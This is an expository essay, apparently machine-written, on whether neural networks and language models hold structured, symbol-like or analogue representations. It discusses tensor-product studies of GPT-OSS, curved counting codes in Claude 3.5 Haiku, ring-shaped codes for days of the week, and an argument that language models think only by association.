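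When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of the network. Roles that counted only from the left worked poorly, as did a formula that ignored order. Having more numbers to adjust does not alone explain the success, because a scheme that identified each letter's position by its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the scheme with distances from both ends, which had 21. When the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant, the formula that ignored order worked well.

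McCoy and colleagues got similar results with four network designs and three tasks. Average accuracy was at least 97 per cent in every combination. These networks had never processed a sentence, so their structured codes can't have come from the structure of English.

The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. A language model produces a vector for every word or punctuation mark at every layer, and the full stop is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from the full stop's vector alone. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, even when the researchers replaced the vector with a tensor product that had roles for subject, verb and object.

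With more complicated sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mainly each word's position. An ordered list of words has a kind of structure, but it doesn't by itself have a subject or a predicate.

### Editing one part of a sentence

The tests with full stops show what a newly trained network can extract, not what the language model uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI. They gave it arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short computer programs and three tasks that involved rewriting English sentences, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with tensor products, kept the original vectors only for the instructions and other fixed text, and let the model answer.

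The best-fitting roles were specific to the task. In the language exercises, they included grammatical positions, such as that of an adjective modifying the object. With these roles, the model's accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal score. Each word's vector also had to include information about the words before it, since formulas that encoded only the current word did worse.

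The researchers then edited these codes. Given the problem −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. They subtracted the code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8 in the same position, which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Other edits moved a word or phrase to a new role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the code for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a longer phrase, such as "near the lawyer", worked 89 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

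The researchers could usually change an item almost as well by editing only the vector for that word. This worked less well for changing a role, because information about structure was spread over the vectors for many words. GPT-OSS therefore doesn't store a sentence as a row of labeled words, although it behaves as if it had access to such labels.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the formula had simply learned a separate code for every pairing of word and role. They fitted it again without certain pairings, so the data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network's codes for the two were unrelated, the first would not help the formula construct the second. In an example with three unfamiliar pairings, the formula could at best assign the three leftover words to the three empty positions at random, which would be right one time in six. In almost every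 network it did much better than chance. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS's codes for arithmetic and one of the small network designs on one task.

We can inspect the representational vehicles in these networks directly, and they mostly have reusable parts. We had no such evidence about the imaginary animal, whose four thoughts might have come from four unrelated switches.

### Close to symbols, but not quite

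Some connectionists expect symbols to disappear from theories of the mind, except as a rough description of what networks do. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected any successful network to implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, favour a view he proposed in 1988, that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

One of the researchers' two reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS failed about a tenth of the time, whereas edits to a true symbol system should always work. This is weak evidence, because an edit could also fail if they had chosen slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors inaccurately.

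The other reason is more persuasive. The separate network had trained only on the real vectors, but it reconstructed complicated sentences more accurately from tensor products. It was right 96 per cent of the time with tensor products and 71 per cent of the time with the full stops in GPT-OSS's middle layer. Someone who learned to read from smudged photocopies would probably find clean print easier in the same way. The network seems to have learned to detect a tensor-product structure that the real vectors contain only roughly.

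If this is right, such networks avoid both halves of the dilemma. Their representations have parts, so they don't merely associate unstructured states, but a theory that described only the symbols would leave out whatever the deviations do. Nobody yet knows how much that is. The deviations may be noise, or, as McCoy and colleagues suspect, they may help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language. Structured codes made of continuously varying numbers would also fit what Piccinini calls a nonclassical language of thought, though his claim is about brains, and nobody has yet looked for tensor products in brain recordings.

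The findings have several limits. The researchers had to supply the roles by hand, and a good fit shows that some structure of this type is present but doesn't identify exactly which one. For instance, roles that mark positions from both ends of a list will always fit at least as well as roles that mark them from one end, even if the network only tracks positions from one end. The tasks were also narrow enough for a short conventional program to do all of them perfectly, unlike summarising a novel or comforting a friend. Finally, the study examined the codes but not how networks build them or how later layers use them.

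Networks with structured codes can still behave unsystematically. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, a network often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured codes only for combinations that appeared in their training. They compare this to word2vec, an older system that stored one vector for each word. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", but if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would never have moved its vector to the right place.

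Fodor inferred from people's systematic abilities that their mental representations are structured. The hedgehog case shows that we can't safely infer systematic abilities from structured representations, because a network can have structured codes for familiar combinations and still be unable to form new ones. It also suggests another way for thought to become systematic, at least in large language models. A model trained on almost every common word in every common position may seldom receive a combination that would expose this weakness.

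### Curves, rings and spokes

Many of the things networks represent, such as numbers, dates and places, have an order or a shape. Researchers have found codes for these that look more like the magnitudes and maps in animal brains than like words.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, decides where to end a line. In some documents, such as old emails, every line stays within a fixed width. A person can see when the space is running out, but the model receives only a sequence of codes for words and parts of words. To predict a line break, it has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line and work out whether the next word will fit.

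In one of their examples, lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because the line would be only 46 characters.

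The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured most of its shape. The curve keeps neighbouring counts close but distinguishable without using many dimensions. On a straight line, the 150 points would either crowd together or stretch over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

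Gurnee and colleagues used the example about aluminium to test whether the model uses the curve. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for another count, leaving the text unchanged. Doing this in only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. When they deleted those dimensions, its predictions became much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere.

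The model's next step also depends on the shape of the curve. Another curve represents the line width, and part of the network rotates one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the limit. The match signals that the end of the line is near. This process does not resemble drawing a conclusion from sentences about 42 and 50.

The curve is much like an animal's number sense. The model's features for larger counts respond to wider ranges, so its code is coarser for large numbers, as Weber's law predicts. But the curve mirrors the counts imperfectly. The vectors for two counts become less alike as the counts move apart, then slightly more alike again at greater distances, because many points have to fit into few dimensions.

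A smooth curve drawn by researchers can also suggest more continuity than a network uses. In several language models, the vectors for the days of the week form a ring in calendar order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a vector in Llama 3.1 along the ring from one day towards another, and the model's answers shifted smoothly through the days in between. When they moved the vector in a straight line across the ring, the answers jumped.

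Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, point out that those edits were made close to the model's output. When they edited an early layer instead, the later layers responded in steps, with little change near each day and a rapid change between days. Their results also supported neither of two possible meanings for a point between Wednesday and Thursday, a time of day or uncertainty about which day it is. Moving the vector up to halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an edit of the same size in a different direction changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the vector towards the centre of the ring instead of along the arc between the days.

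The model therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. The ring could still be an analogue representation, because the seven states may mirror the order of the days, like the jumping hour hand in Lewis's example. The model might also make little use of the ring when calculating with days, since Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models can arrange a cycle in a circle without using the circle to do arithmetic.

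When asked which month is four months after June, for example, Llama 3.1 apparently adds 6 and 4 using patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the model only to make these patterns more regular, without correcting its answers. Its accuracy on a set of such questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent. But when they copied the improved patterns into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent. The training must have changed something else that matters, so regular patterns like these are at best part of the explanation of what a model does.

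Curved codes and tensor products can be used together, because a filler's vector can be any list of numbers, including a point on a curve. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that several models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and that deleting the helix harms addition about as much as deleting the entire layer. A model could bind one point on such a curve to the role of first number and another to the role of second number. The format would then combine numbers in a word-like way, while its representation of each number would be analogue.

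### Do language models only associate?

Even if a network's representations have parts, it may not reason with them. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Their argument is about how one thought leads to another, not about the format of the thoughts.

An association is a link through which one mental state activates another, as the thought of Paris may bring France to mind. Reasons alone don't change an association. Someone who was sick after eating a fish dish may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that the real cause was poison. Two processes can change an association. In *extinction*, the link weakens because one item keeps appearing without the other, as when a bell rings many times and no food follows. In *counterconditioning*, one item acquires a new positive or negative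 value, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard.

The argument has two premises.

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental transition, and reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to change a language model's mental transitions directly.
3. So if language models have mental transitions, these are probably associative.

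To defend the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways of changing what a model does. Further training on text is like extinction. A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough text in which the words don't occur together. Training on people's ratings is like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Adjusting a setting that makes the output more or less random changes behaviour, but doesn't target any particular transition.

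Conversation is the hard case, because a model told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. They reply that a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged and that its beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. A thinker can act only for reasons it believes, so nothing a user types can become one of the model's reasons.

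This reply seems too quick. The weights of the Othello network also stay the same during a game, but its internal state for each disc changes as moves come in and guides its predictions. If a user tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas and this changes its answers for the rest of the conversation, an activation state may be functioning much like a belief. That state will not last, but a person who can't form lasting memories can still change their mind during an argument. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts.

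We also can't be sure how a transition works from the way it changes. A teacher could drill a child in long division by marking each answer right or wrong until the mistakes stopped. That resembles counterconditioning, but the child may end up following a rule that works for new numbers. Training could likewise produce a rule-like procedure in a network. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the child, unlike the model, can also respond to an explanation. The dispute would then return to whether models respond to reasons in conversation.

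They are right that structured representations don't guarantee inference. A person might associate the whole sentence "it is raining" with the whole sentence "the match is off", and the structure of the sentences would have no effect on the move from one to the other. They also cite Klein's argument that language models represent structure but probably don't have structured representations. These differ because number 12 in a catalogue could stand for a sentence with a subject and an object without having any parts itself.

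McCoy and colleagues could edit one part of a representation and leave the others alone, which counts against Klein's conclusion, at least for the tasks they studied. Their results also make pure association less plausible. Swapping the 7 and the 3 in 7 + −6 × 3 should change the answer from −11 to −39, although the numbers and signs are the same. Edits of this type to GPT-OSS's internal codes worked 98 per cent of the time, so its answers depend on how the numbers are arranged. The model still may not follow a rule of arithmetic, since it may combine many learned shortcuts, each sensitive to arrangement. Settling this would require tracing the steps from the codes to the answer.

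### The text a network reads and writes

The format of a network's representations can differ from the format of its training data, so a language model that learns from sentences need not think in them. The training text shapes the model's weights, but the vehicles are the resulting activation vectors. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from text, yet it represents the length of a line on a curve. The small networks that reversed letters developed codes with fillers and roles, although they never received a sentence.

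Another mistake is to treat the sentences a model writes as its internal states. Language models produce text one piece at a time. The program adds each new piece to the text so far, and the model computes activation vectors for it. A model can therefore write out the steps of a problem and use them as it continues, much as a person does long division on paper. The written steps are vehicles in the full sense, since they can be wrong and they affect what happens next. They are also plainly sentence-like, but they lie outside the activations, just as the figures on the paper lie outside the person's brain.

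If the model works out −2 + 3 × −4 in this way, it may first write that 3 × −4 is −12. That result then exists both as digits in the text and as numbers in the activation vectors. An experimenter could change the written −12 to −20 and let the model continue. A final answer of −22 would mean that the model was relying on the text, while −14 would mean that it was relying on activations it had computed from the original problem. Neither result would show that those activations had the format of a sentence.

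Written reasoning may still give a system abilities that its internal codes alone would not. A model that rereads its argument and corrects a faulty step behaves as if it were thinking about its own thoughts, which Bermúdez believes people need a public language to do. Even if he is right that this kind of checking requires sentences, they could all be in the text the model writes rather than in its internal codes.
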